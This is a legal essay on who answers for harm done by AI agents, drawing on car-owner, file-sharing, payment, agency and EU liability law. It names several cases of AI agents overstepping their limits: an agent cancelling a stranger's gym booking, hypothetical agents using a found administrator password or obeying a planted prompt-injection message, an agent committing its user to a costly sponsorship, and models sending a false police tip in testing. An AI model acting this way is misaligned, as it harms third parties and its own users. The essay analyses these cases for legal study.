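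In another case, a son drove his father's car through someone's house and caused nearly $190,000 of damage. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Evidence the Son Was Driving His Father's Car Without His Father's Permission* (2017), the father's evidence that he had not given permission was too weak for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but he could still try to persuade a jury.

The law's main purpose is to give injured people access to "a financially responsible insured person", in the words of a ruling quoted by New York Appellate Digest. Section 388 accordingly requires an owner's insurance policy to cover this liability. PropertyCasualty360's *Updating NY statute and restoring liability protection for vehicle owners* (2022) adds that legislators also wanted owners to lend their cars carefully and not to escape liability through self-serving claims that the driver had no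 permission. This second purpose explains why courts give so little weight to an owner's own word.

Florida holds car owners liable for other drivers' negligence without relying on a presumption. Since *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), its courts have treated the car as a dangerous instrumentality, meaning a thing so hazardous that an owner who entrusts it to someone else is liable for that person's negligence, however careful the owner was. It rarely matters if the driver exceeded the owner's permission. In *Susco Car Rental System v. Leonard* (1959), the rental contract did not authorize the person driving the car, but the Florida Supreme Court held that only theft or something close to it would relieve the company of liability. The legislature later capped private owners' liability when they lend a car. The basic limits are $100,000 for one injured person, $300,000 for all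 injuries in one accident and $50,000 for property damage, with up to $500,000 more for economic losses if the driver has too little insurance.

These rules were expensive for companies that rent out thousands of cars. In 2005, Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which stops states from holding rental and leasing companies vicariously liable for their customers' driving unless the company was itself negligent or did something else wrong (Nevada Lawyer, *Case Summaries*, 2025). Supporters argued that a few states' laws were raising rental prices for everyone and driving small firms out of business, and that a rental company cannot supervise its customers on the road. A federal appeals court upheld the amendment in *Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental* (2008), a case from Florida.

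The amendment moved part of the cost to people injured by renters with little insurance, but it left them some protection by preserving state laws on financial responsibility. Nevada, for example, makes short-term rental companies that fail to provide minimum insurance jointly liable with the customer, and the case in Nevada Lawyer held that this rule survives the amendment.

A company that supplies AI agents by subscription could ask Congress for similar relief, but its case would be weaker. A rental company has little control over how a customer drives, while an agent supplier can restrict what its software does even after the customer starts using it.

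### German internet subscribers

In file-sharing cases, a copyright owner sees an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and learns the subscriber's name from the internet provider. Much as a number plate doesn't show who was driving, the address doesn't show who in the household was using the connection.

German courts deal with this in two stages, set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bastei Lübbe GmbH & Co. KG v Michael Strotzer* (2018). They presume that the subscriber shared the file if nobody else could have used the connection at the time. If the connection was insecure, or the subscriber knowingly let others use it, the presumption does not apply, and the subscriber must explain who else had independent access and could have shared the file. This secondary burden of presenting facts is lighter than the burden of persuasion, because the subscriber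 must give a credible account but does not have to prove who shared the file. Once the subscriber has given that account, the claimant must again prove that the subscriber was responsible, as the Bundesgerichtshof (2017), Germany's highest civil court, confirmed.

The leading case is *BearShare*, which the Bundesgerichtshof decided in January 2014. Music companies sued a man whose adult stepson had shared songs over the family's internet connection. According to marken.legal's *Filesharing case law in the course of time*, the court held that subscribers are not liable for file-sharing by adult relatives unless they had grounds to suspect it, and that they need not warn or monitor those relatives in advance. The court relied on the trust between family members and on adults' responsibility for their own conduct.

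Later decisions settled how much a subscriber must explain. In *Tauschbörse III* (2015), the Bundesgerichtshof held that a subscriber could not merely assert a theoretical possibility that others in the household had used the connection. In *Afterlife* (2016), the court did not require a husband to keep records of his wife's internet use or search her computer. In 2017, however, parents who had found out which of their children had shared an album but refused to name the child had to pay.

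Michael Strotzer's case tested how far family privacy could protect an internet subscriber from liability. Someone had shared an audiobook over his connection in May 2010. Strotzer said that his computer was off when the file was shared and that his parents also had access to the connection, but that as far as he knew they had neither the audiobook nor file-sharing software and did not know the work existed. A local court dismissed the publisher's claim. The appeal court thought Strotzer had probably shared the file, but believed that German case law let him avoid liability by naming a relative with access, without saying when or how that person had used the connection.

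The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an internet subscriber cannot escape liability "simply by naming a family member" (*The owner of an internet connection used for copyright infringements through file-sharing*, 2018). The law firm Wiggin notes in its summary that the ruling applies only if the copyright owner has no other effective way to prove who was responsible. German courts could therefore keep protecting families if they gave claimants another effective way to prove this, such as an order to disclose evidence. The decision interprets EU directives on intellectual property, so it does not require a presumption in other kinds of cases.

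If German courts extended this duty to AI agents, they could demand more from an account holder than from a parent. Asking a parent what a son did online intrudes on family life, but an account holder would not have to spy on or accuse a relative to disclose an agent's instructions and action log. Disclosure can still raise privacy problems, especially if the log contains other people's messages.

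### The eBay necklace and the shared connection

In *Halzband*, decided in March 2009, the Bundesgerichtshof took a stricter approach to online accounts. Cartier companies sued a man for infringing their rights after a necklace was listed on his eBay account as being in the style of Cartier. He said his wife had placed the advertisement without his knowledge.

The court held that an account holder who fails to keep his login details safe can be liable as if he had placed the listing himself, even if he did not know about it. An eBay account shows other users whom they are dealing with, and a careless holder makes that information unreliable. The basic fact is thus an infringement through an account whose login the holder failed to guard, and the law treats the act as his. He can avoid this result by showing that he took proper care of the login, but not by proving that his wife typed the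 listing.

In 2010 the same court declined to extend *Halzband* to internet connections. A subscriber may let anyone use a home connection, so an IP address is not meant to identify one person. In 2011 the court also declined to apply *Halzband* to contracts, in a case where a woman's partner had used her eBay account to offer bar fittings for sale. It held that careless storage of her password did not bind her to the sale, because under contract law that depended on whether she had authorised her partner or had led the buyer to believe that she had.

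American courts have been more reluctant to draw conclusions from a subscriber's name. The copyright owner of the film *The Cobbler* traced downloads to an address in Portland, Oregon, and sent 400 infringement notices without getting a reply. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018), records from the internet provider Comcast then identified the subscriber as Thomas Gonzales. He ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. The copyright owner questioned him under oath but still did not learn who had downloaded the film.

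The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim. According to the summary in Stanford Fair Use's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), being the registered subscriber does not by itself support a reasonable inference that the subscriber infringed the copyright, so the claimant "must allege something more". Gonzales also had no duty to police his connection, because the claimant did not allege that he had encouraged anyone to infringe.

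In Germany, Gonzales would have had to say who lived in the home and could have used the connection. That might not have identified the culprit either, so when a subscriber cooperates, the two systems differ less in practice than they seem to. They differ most when a subscriber says nothing, because a German court can then hold the silence against him. *Cobbler Nevada* does not prevent a legislature from creating a presumption for AI agents, but it illustrates how weak the inference from a subscriber's name to the culprit becomes when many people share the connection.

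### Bank customers and unauthorised payments

Congress placed the burden of proof for disputed electronic payments on banks in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, a bank that wants a customer to bear a disputed transfer must prove that the transfer was authorised or that the conditions for charging the customer are met. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a customer who waits more than two business days after learning of the theft. A customer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can bear further losses.

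The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by a trade group for retail banks, credits these rules with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. It also makes sense for banks to bear the burden of proof, because they design the security checks, keep the transaction records and can spread fraud losses across many customers.

An exception in Regulation E, which implements the act, matters more for AI agents. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. The official commentary in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, makes the customer "fully liable" even if that person exceeds the authority given. The customer can prevent further liability only by telling the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

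If a thief spends $400 with a stolen debit card and the customer reports it the next day, the customer pays at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If the customer instead lends the card to a cousin to buy $40 of groceries, and the cousin spends $400, the customer pays all $400.

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent is in the cousin's position. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a memo from the law firm Goodwin, treats the matter as largely settled and describes a transfer as "presumed authorized" once the consumer supplies credentials for an agent to make payments. "Presumed" is misleading here, because proof that the agent disobeyed its instructions does not rebut the presumption. The rule works more like the conclusive presumptions that amount to substantive law.

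The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether giving an agent access counts as handing over a card. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) also finds no clear framework for an agent that orders the wrong item or quantity. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), the bank lawyer Lande warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. In his example, an agent buys 260 chicken nuggets, and the customer might argue that the purchase brought no benefit or that someone fraudulently persuaded them to trust the agent with the card.

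Goodwin's reading is better for an ordinary mistake. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify. But if a company runs the agent, the customer has given the card to an organisation, and the exception applies. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, the customer is most naturally seen as having made the payment with a tool, so nobody else initiated it. The customer pays in either case. Lande's arguments don't change this. Lack of benefit is an additional requirement for an unauthorised transfer and does not cancel the exception. An honest developer whose agent orders too many nuggets has not defrauded anyone. But neither Goodwin nor Lande cites a court decision on an agent's purchase.

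The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* classify payments made with stolen or fraudulently obtained login details as unauthorised. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* separates stolen credentials from cases where a genuine agent makes a purchase that its user disputes. Prompt injection does not fit neatly into either category, because the attacker never obtains the card but manipulates software that has it. Who pays could then depend on the burden of proof. The bank would have to prove that the payment was authorised, but the customer or the agent's provider holds the log that would show the attack.

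A separate statute sets a similar rule for credit cards. The card issuer must prove that the user had authority, but apparent authority is enough, which means that the cardholder's conduct led others to believe the user had authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin expects merchants to bear most of those losses.

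None of this settles a customer's claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags before a connecting flight. The outcome would depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and which records exist. Visa now requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instructions and keep transaction records, so its rules may produce evidence that the statutes do not require.

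### Electronic agents in contract law

Nearly every state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, though New York has not. The Act defines an electronic agent to include a computer program that acts without a person reviewing each action, a definition that easily covers today's AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association quotes the Act's provision that two such programs can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

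Under section 9 of the statute, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A login record is therefore evidence but does not create a presumption. The account holder can respond with any evidence that someone else was responsible, such as proof that the password was stolen. The purpose was to give electronic dealings the same legal effect as paper ones, without making them easier or harder to attribute.

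The official comments add that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left it to courts to adapt the definition. The act covers only transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. If American law applied, it could help the organisers in Davos hold Heyneman to the sponsorship his agent accepted, but the removed gym customer had no transaction with Andrew.

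### Which rule fits an agent that harms a stranger

| Rule | Basic fact | What follows | What defeats it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York cars | Defendant owned the car | Court presumes the driver had permission | Substantial evidence that the driver did not | Victims need an insured defendant |
| Florida cars | Owner entrusted the car to the driver | Owner answers for the driver's negligence, without any presumption | Theft or something close to it | Cars are dangerous |
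| German file-sharing | Subscriber's connection, which nobody else could use | Court presumes the subscriber shared the file | A specific account of who else had access | Subscriber knows the household |
| German eBay accounts | Infringement through an account with a poorly guarded login | Law treats the act as the holder's | Proof that the holder guarded the login | Others rely on the account to identify people |
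| American file-sharing | Subscriber's connection | No presumption | Not needed | Many people can share a connection |
| American bank transfers | Customer disputes a transfer | Bank must prove authorisation | Proof that the customer authorised it or handed over the card | Banks control security and can spread losses |
| Electronic Transactions Act | Record linked to a person | No presumption, but the link is evidence | Any evidence that someone else acted | Equal treatment of paper and electronic dealings |

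*Halzband* comes closest to the gym case. Cartier, like the removed customer, was a stranger to the account holder and could identify only the account. The case for attributing the act to Andrew is stronger, because he gave his agent access on purpose, while the husband in *Halzband* only left his password unguarded. A gym account also resembles an eBay account more than an IP address, since it is supposed to represent one member. A company account through which hundreds of people run agents would not represent one person in this way.

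Attribution would not establish that Andrew was careless with his agent. Even in copyright cases, German law awards damages only for intentional or negligent infringement. The file-sharing cases offer a better model for deciding whether he was careless, because they require the person with inside knowledge to explain what happened but leave the burden of persuasion on the claimant. Andrew would have to disclose what he told the agent and which permissions it had. The customer could then use his answer, but would still lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

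The payment rules fit AI agents less well. They divide losses between a bank and its own customer, and the customer they relieve of liability never gave anyone access. But they support two ideas that a law on agents could borrow: people who hand over access should bear the risk of misuse until they withdraw it, and a company that controls the security and the records can reasonably bear the burden of proof.

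Car-owner law gives the strongest reason for making Andrew pay even if he was careful, because it protects strangers from a risk the owner chose to create. But the presumption would add little, since Andrew does not deny that he let the agent use his account. Owners are also liable only for a driver's *negligence*. A legislature that copied section 388 for AI agents would have to define negligence by software. Otherwise, the customer could prove permission without establishing any wrong for which Andrew was liable.

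## Respondeat superior: answering for an AI agent as for an employee

Many proposals for AI agents start from respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the long-established rule that employers are liable for their workers' wrongs. The rule would help the removed gym customer, because an employer cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. But like New York's law on borrowed cars, it makes one party pay for another's wrong, so a court would first have to decide whether an AI agent can commit one.

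### What the claimant must prove

Suppose a bakery's delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. To make the bakery pay, the cyclist must prove that the driver was its employee, that the driver committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) and that the tort fell within the scope of the driver's employment. If the cyclist proves all this, the bakery is liable even if it hired and trained the driver well. If the bakery was itself careless, for example by hiring someone with a string of driving convictions, the cyclist has a separate claim for that.

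In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) gives the usual reasons for the rule. An employer who entrusts risky work to others should in fairness bear the harm that work causes. The employer can also absorb or insure against the cost more easily, and will choose, train and monitor its staff more carefully if it has to pay. The rule also protects victims when the employee can't afford to compensate them. Lior considers this last reason fundamental for AI agents, which never have money of their own.

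To decide what falls within the scope of employment, American judges often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of case law. The scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. If the driver stops for coffee between deliveries, lawyers call the stop a "detour", and the bakery usually remains liable. If the driver takes the van to the seaside for the day, the trip is a "frolic", and the cyclist can sue only the driver.

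An employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a London bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and damaged it. His employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The judges still upheld the verdict against the employer, because a driver who blocks a competitor to win passengers is doing his employer's business, even if he does it badly.

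A business is generally not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, such as a courier firm that a bakery pays by the parcel. American courts distinguish contractors from employees mainly by whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done or only what it should achieve. A hirer can still be liable for a contractor's torts in some cases, such as when the work is especially dangerous or the law does not let the hirer delegate the duty.

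Andrew gave his agent a goal and left the method to the software, much as he would have with a contractor. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that a control test would reward the wrong behaviour, because operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". This problem is serious if judges ask how much control the deployer exercised, but less so if they ask how much the deployer was entitled to exercise, since Andrew could have restricted or stopped his agent whether or not he did. The contractor exception also makes little sense for software, which has no assets or insurance of its own. A courier firm has both, so the cyclist can sue it instead of the bakery. Control is harder to assign when several parties share it, as when one employer lends a worker to another.

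### The German version lets careful employers escape

Section 831 of the German Civil Code gives employers a defence that is unavailable under respondeat superior. The claimant must prove that the principal appointed a helper to do a task, and that the helper unlawfully harmed the claimant while doing it. The law then presumes that the principal was careless in choosing or supervising the helper, and that this carelessness caused the harm. The principal escapes liability by disproving either point, and bears the burden of persuasion on both. A German bakery that had checked its driver's licence and references and supervised the driver properly would not have to pay the cyclist under this section, although an American bakery would have to pay under respondeat superior.

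Large German employers could often prove that they had taken care, sometimes just by showing that they had carefully chosen the manager who supervised the worker. Judges responded by requiring businesses to organise their operations safely and by extending liability in contract, where a party is liable for its helpers' fault and cannot use this defence. If a legislature makes a presumption about AI agents too easy to rebut, its courts might work around it in the same way.

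Section 831 refers to the appointment of a "person", so it could cover software only by analogy. If a German court accepted the analogy, Andrew would have to show that he had chosen a suitable agent and set sensible limits, or that the removal would have happened even with such care. Ten years of safe driving are good evidence that an employer chose a driver carefully, but an agent's clean record may lose its value as evidence when an update replaces the underlying model.

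The section suits AI agents better than the American rule does in one respect, because it doesn't require the helper to have been at fault. The harm only has to be unlawful, which German lawyers usually infer from an injury to someone's body or property. If an agent damaged someone's equipment, the owner would therefore not have to prove that the software was careless, although the deployer could reply that a careful person would have acted in the same way. The gym customer would have a harder time, because losing a place in a queue is not an injury to body or property.

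### An unlawful route to a lawful goal

Andrew's goal, a better place on the waitlist, was lawful, but his agent reached it by cancelling a stranger's reservation. A court could define the agent's scope by the instruction Andrew gave, the permissions he granted or the purpose the act served, and whether the cancellation fell within that scope depends on the definition. The table compares the results for the actual cancellation and three invented variations. In the permissions column, "inside" assumes that access to Andrew's gym account counts as permission to do anything that can be done through the account.

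| What the agent did | Instruction | Permissions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the customer after Andrew asked whether it could move him up | Unclear | Inside | Inside |
| Removed the customer although Andrew had told it to leave other people's bookings alone | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Found an administrator's password online and used it to move Andrew up | Unclear | Outside | Inside |
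| Obeyed a planted message and cancelled bookings for an attacker's benefit | Outside | Inside | Outside |

Instructions are a poor guide to what an agent may do because people delegate tasks to avoid spelling everything out. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The request does not specify the website, products or sales methods. The Restatement fills such gaps for human agents, who may do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives and must interpret their instructions reasonably. A court could apply the same standard to software and ask whether a reasonable assistant would have understood Andrew's question as permission to remove someone. A reasonable assistant probably would not have, so the removal would fall outside his instruction and the customer would have no claim. Deployers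 could also protect themselves by adding "do nothing unlawful" to every request.

Permissions are easier to prove, because account settings usually leave a record. But a test based on permissions would excuse the deployer in the third row, where the agent behaved worst.

The purpose test is closest to employment law and leads to the same result as *Limpus* in the second row, where the agent breaks an express prohibition to get Andrew what he wants. It also covers the stolen password. It is weakest on prompt injection, where the agent acts for an attacker whom the victim may never find. The victim could still argue that the deployer was negligent in letting an agent with access to valuable accounts read untrusted text.

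Lior would not draw any of these distinctions. She argues that a principal is liable for whatever its AI agent does, even when the agent pursues its task in a way nobody wanted, because people build agents to perform particular functions. Agents, she writes, "have no frolics to engage in". Kolt finds similar claims in decades-old scholarship, which he notes predates current agents. He sees limited but growing evidence that some AI agents pursue something like self-interest, and an agent that did so would fit the legal description of a frolic fairly well.

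Lior's point about money better supports her conclusion. The cyclist can sue a driver who was on a frolic, but nobody can sue an agent, so every limit on scope leaves some victims with no one to claim from. But with no limits, a deployer would pay even for what an attacker made the agent do.

### Whether software can commit a tort

Settling the scope would not help the customer if the AI agent had committed no tort. The objection is that an employer answers for an employee's breach of duty, but the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent has none to breach. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, puts this most clearly, comparing the demand that AI systems follow the law to the same demand made of cows or rocks. Kolt adds that under the Restatement only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, and a person is an individual, an organisation, a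 government or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations.

Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor who favours strict liability for dangerous AI, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning alongside the Trump administration's argument that existing liability law works better than new rules. If Weil is right, some victims could not win the lawsuits the administration is relying on.

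Stanciuc gives two examples of how the gap arises. The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system on its own. In the second example, Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police during testing. Knowingly doing that is an offence in many places, but a model cannot be guilty of an offence, and staff who were unaware of the tip would not meet the knowledge requirement.

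Existing law already covers some harms caused by AI agents. Someone who orders an agent to break into a computer is responsible for the break-in, and a deployer who carelessly grants an agent too much access can be liable in negligence. The victim is left without a claim when everyone behaved reasonably, or when someone was careless but the victim cannot prove it. Respondeat superior would help in both situations, but only if the law treated the agent's act as a wrong.

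### Supplying the missing wrong

The Institute for Law & AI would solve the problem by placing duties on the agents themselves. Agents would become "legal actors" with obligations but no rights, so an agent could literally break the law. Its deployer could then be liable for the breach, as an employer is for an employee's. The institute takes no position on whether AI systems should eventually have rights.

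The alternative, which the institute calls the fictive approach, is to ask whether the agent's act would have been unlawful if a human had done it. This is simpler because it needs no new legal category. The institute's main objection is that the comparison will stop working as agents become less like people. Agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a jury could not easily imagine a human doing the same. The comparison would also not work for laws written only for AI, because no human could break them.

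These are good reasons to expect trouble later, but in many present cases it is easy to imagine a person in the agent's place. A human assistant who knowingly cancelled a stranger's booking to benefit an employer would have done something wrong, and jurors could easily picture it. The institute accepts that the fictive approach could also support respondeat superior. It objects mainly that this would require a further change in the law, but its own proposal requires a larger change. For compensation claims, a statute requiring courts to judge an agent's act as if a person had committed it would probably be enough for now.

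A court would still have to deal with states of mind, because many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that judges can do this without finding that an AI agent has a mind. As Kolt summarises their argument, the law can attribute intentions to an agent or apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human. In the gym case, anyone who cancels the first reservation on a list can expect the person who made it to lose their place, so a court could treat the agent as having intended that result without deciding whether it intended anything.

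Choosing the standard of care is harder. Under the Restatement, a human agent with special skills must meet a higher standard. Kolt worries that if courts applied this rule to software, well-funded companies might avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to firms that would do it less safely. He also doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

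Kolt accordingly uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not propose applying it directly to AI agents. The idea most useful to victims is the Restatement's rule that principals are liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, even if the agent committed no tort. He would divide liability among developers, deployers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Lior likewise looks for whoever had the most influence over the agent. She expects this to be the developer at first and increasingly the operator or owner as agents become common. She would hold joint principals liable together.

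One can also drop the employment analogy and treat the agent as the deployer's instrument, so that Andrew himself removed the customer. Older scholarship compared software agents to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Kolt rejects these comparisons as outdated because current systems can deceive people and withhold information. The legal argument can hold despite this criticism, because someone who chooses an unpredictable instrument can still be responsible for using it.

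If a court treats the AI agent as an instrument, a customer need not prove that the agent committed a tort or acted within the scope of employment, but a customer suing in negligence must still prove that Andrew was careless.

### Courts that treat AI output as the company's own

Courts have so far preferred to attribute an AI system's output directly to the business that uses it. Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in his family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued in its defence that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*).

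The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also considered Moffatt's own conduct, including his enquiries about bereavement fares and his persistence in seeking a refund, according to a passage quoted by the German law firm Kanzlei Dr. Bahr. Moffatt won by showing that the airline itself had been careless, so he did not have to show that a chatbot can commit a tort.

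Schneier, a security technologist, concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that companies cannot escape liability by replacing staff with software.

A German company tried a similar defence in a case that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, which sells beauty treatments, had a chatbot that falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, available from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the answer. The judges regarded the chatbot as just a technical means of communicating with customers. They found that the company had enough control over the chatbot because,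 after the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

Moffatt's award rested on negligence, and the Hamm case was mainly about an order to stop making false claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting that the two rulings may point towards strict liability in practice for what a company's website chatbot tells people. As of June 2026, the firm knew of no similar American decision, though California had already barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

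The German ruling on Google's AI summaries attracted more attention. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies. A search for one of them and the German word for "scam" had produced an "AI Overview", a generated summary above the search results, that linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps. The system had confused them with other businesses, and none of the pages it cited made that link.

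Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and search engines in Germany are liable for such information only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the summary used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared in no source, and because Google alone could influence the system's algorithms. The judges also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the false claims, so treating the summary like a list of links would have left the publishers without adequate protection. This gap is much like the one Weil describes, and the judges treated it as a reason to attribute the statement to Google.

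The burden of proof also affected the result. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that Google had to prove that factual claims damaging to the publishers' reputation were true, and failed. The summary's claim that one publisher worked with a debt collection agency was not damaging enough to shift the burden, so the publishers had to prove it was false, and they lost on that point.

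The ruling's reach is uncertain. The court granted an interim injunction, for which fault is irrelevant, and did not award damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the ruling as part of a convergence among German courts that includes decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm.

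On 1 June, however, a Berlin court declined to treat AI Overviews about cheaper imitations of branded perfumes as Google's own use of the trade marks. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reads the Munich and Berlin decisions as taking markedly different views of what a search engine does. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers them compatible. That reading is more convincing because the perfume summaries stayed close to the linked pages, and the test in trade mark law is whether a company uses a mark to promote its own goods.

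For an agent like Andrew's, the Hamm and Munich rulings could support holding different parties liable. Google both built and ran its system, so the Munich judges did not have to choose between developer and deployer. Because they emphasized influence over the algorithms, their reasoning would support holding Anthropic or OpenClaw liable more readily than Andrew. Aesthetify said that an outside firm had built its chatbot, but the Hamm court held it liable because it used the chatbot and could set limits on it, as Andrew could with his agent. But all these cases concern statements to the public or to customers, and none of the courts had to decide who answers for an agent that acts inside a third party's computer system.

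### Presuming the tort, the scope or both

A presumption can supply a fact that the claimant cannot prove, but whether software can commit a tort is a question of law. A legislature that wanted to use respondeat superior would therefore have to settle that question first, for example by treating an agent's conduct as a tort if a person who did the same thing would have committed one. Courts could then presume, as a matter of fact, that the agent's conduct met this test.

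The gym customer would invoke a presumed tort by proving that Andrew's agent had cancelled a reservation that was not Andrew's. The court would then presume that the agent had acted wrongfully, and Andrew could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the booking system had listed the reservation as his. The presumption would add little in this case, because the cancellation and the agent's message already suggest a wrong. It would matter more if an agent had rejected a job applicant or sold someone's shares, because the act itself might be proper and only the agent's records would show whether something had gone wrong.

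A presumption of scope is better justified. Once the claimant proved that the agent belonged to Andrew and had acted through his account, the court would presume that it was working for him. This will usually be true, and Andrew holds the instructions and settings that would disprove it. Under the purpose test, he could rebut the presumption by showing prompt injection, but not just by showing that he had forbidden the act.

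Kolt mentions an opposite presumption, that an AI agent was disloyal to its user unless it can explain how its actions served the user's interests. This might protect Heyneman, whose agent committed him to an expensive sponsorship in Davos, in a dispute with the agent's supplier. But if an injured stranger sued, it would help the deployer, who could argue that a disloyal agent had acted outside its scope. A statute containing both presumptions would have to limit each to its own kind of dispute.

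If a legislature presumed the tort and the scope, Andrew would have to pay unless he proved that the agent had done nothing wrong or had not been working for him. Evidence that he had chosen and supervised the agent carefully would be irrelevant, as it is for the American bakery. To spare careful deployers, the legislature could follow section 831 and presume carelessness in selection or supervision instead. The customer would then lose if Andrew proved he had been careful, even if the agent had clearly done something that would be wrong for a human.

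## What is presumed: fault, causation and defect in European law

European institutions have drafted liability rules for AI that presume fault, causation or defect. The European Parliament asked for a presumption of fault in 2020. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a presumption of causation in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Only a directive on defective products has become law, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. In certain cases it requires courts to presume a defect, the causal link between a defect and the damage, or both. All three texts drew on a 2019 expert report.

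### Missing logs and broken safety rules

The widest range of presumptions appears in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the Commission. The report recommends strict liability for operators of technology that operates in public and can do serious harm, such as AI-driven robots on the street. In other cases the claimant would normally have to prove fault. But once the claimant had proved that the technology caused the harm, a court could reverse the burden of proving fault if meeting it was disproportionately difficult or expensive. The defendant would then have to show that it had taken care, for instance in choosing, monitoring and maintaining the system.

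The experts proposed requiring producers to build in logging where the records are usually essential for working out what went wrong, provided the cost and the effect on other people's rights were proportionate. If the log did not exist, or the operator withheld it, the court would presume whatever the claimant needed the log to prove. In the report's example, two self-driving cars crash after exchanging signals about which should enter a lane first, and the owner of one refuses to disclose its data. The court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went first itself.

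If her car had never recorded the signals, she would still have to pay, but she could recover the money from the manufacturer. This partly answers the objection that a presumption is unfair to a party that never had the records. But the experts did not want every product to keep logs. They thought an AI-equipped doll should not, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good.

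Breaking a safety rule would also reverse the burden of proof on causation, fault or defect, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose hackers get into a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim shows that an internet-connected kettle fell short of the legal security standard. The kettle's maker would then have to prove that the hackers came in through something else. The experts also considered presuming that a company that follows the rules is not at fault, but rejected this because the technology changes faster than the rules.

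On causation, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggested adding together the probabilities of all the possible causes for which one party is responsible. Suppose a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The cause may be that the retailer missed an update or that an employee overloaded the robot, but it may also be a hacker, some teenagers or a falling roof tile. Suppose, for illustration, that the missed update and the overloading each have a 35% chance of being the cause. A pedestrian who had to prove one of them would fail, because neither is more likely than not. Together they reach 70%, so the retailer would have to prove that neither caused the injury.

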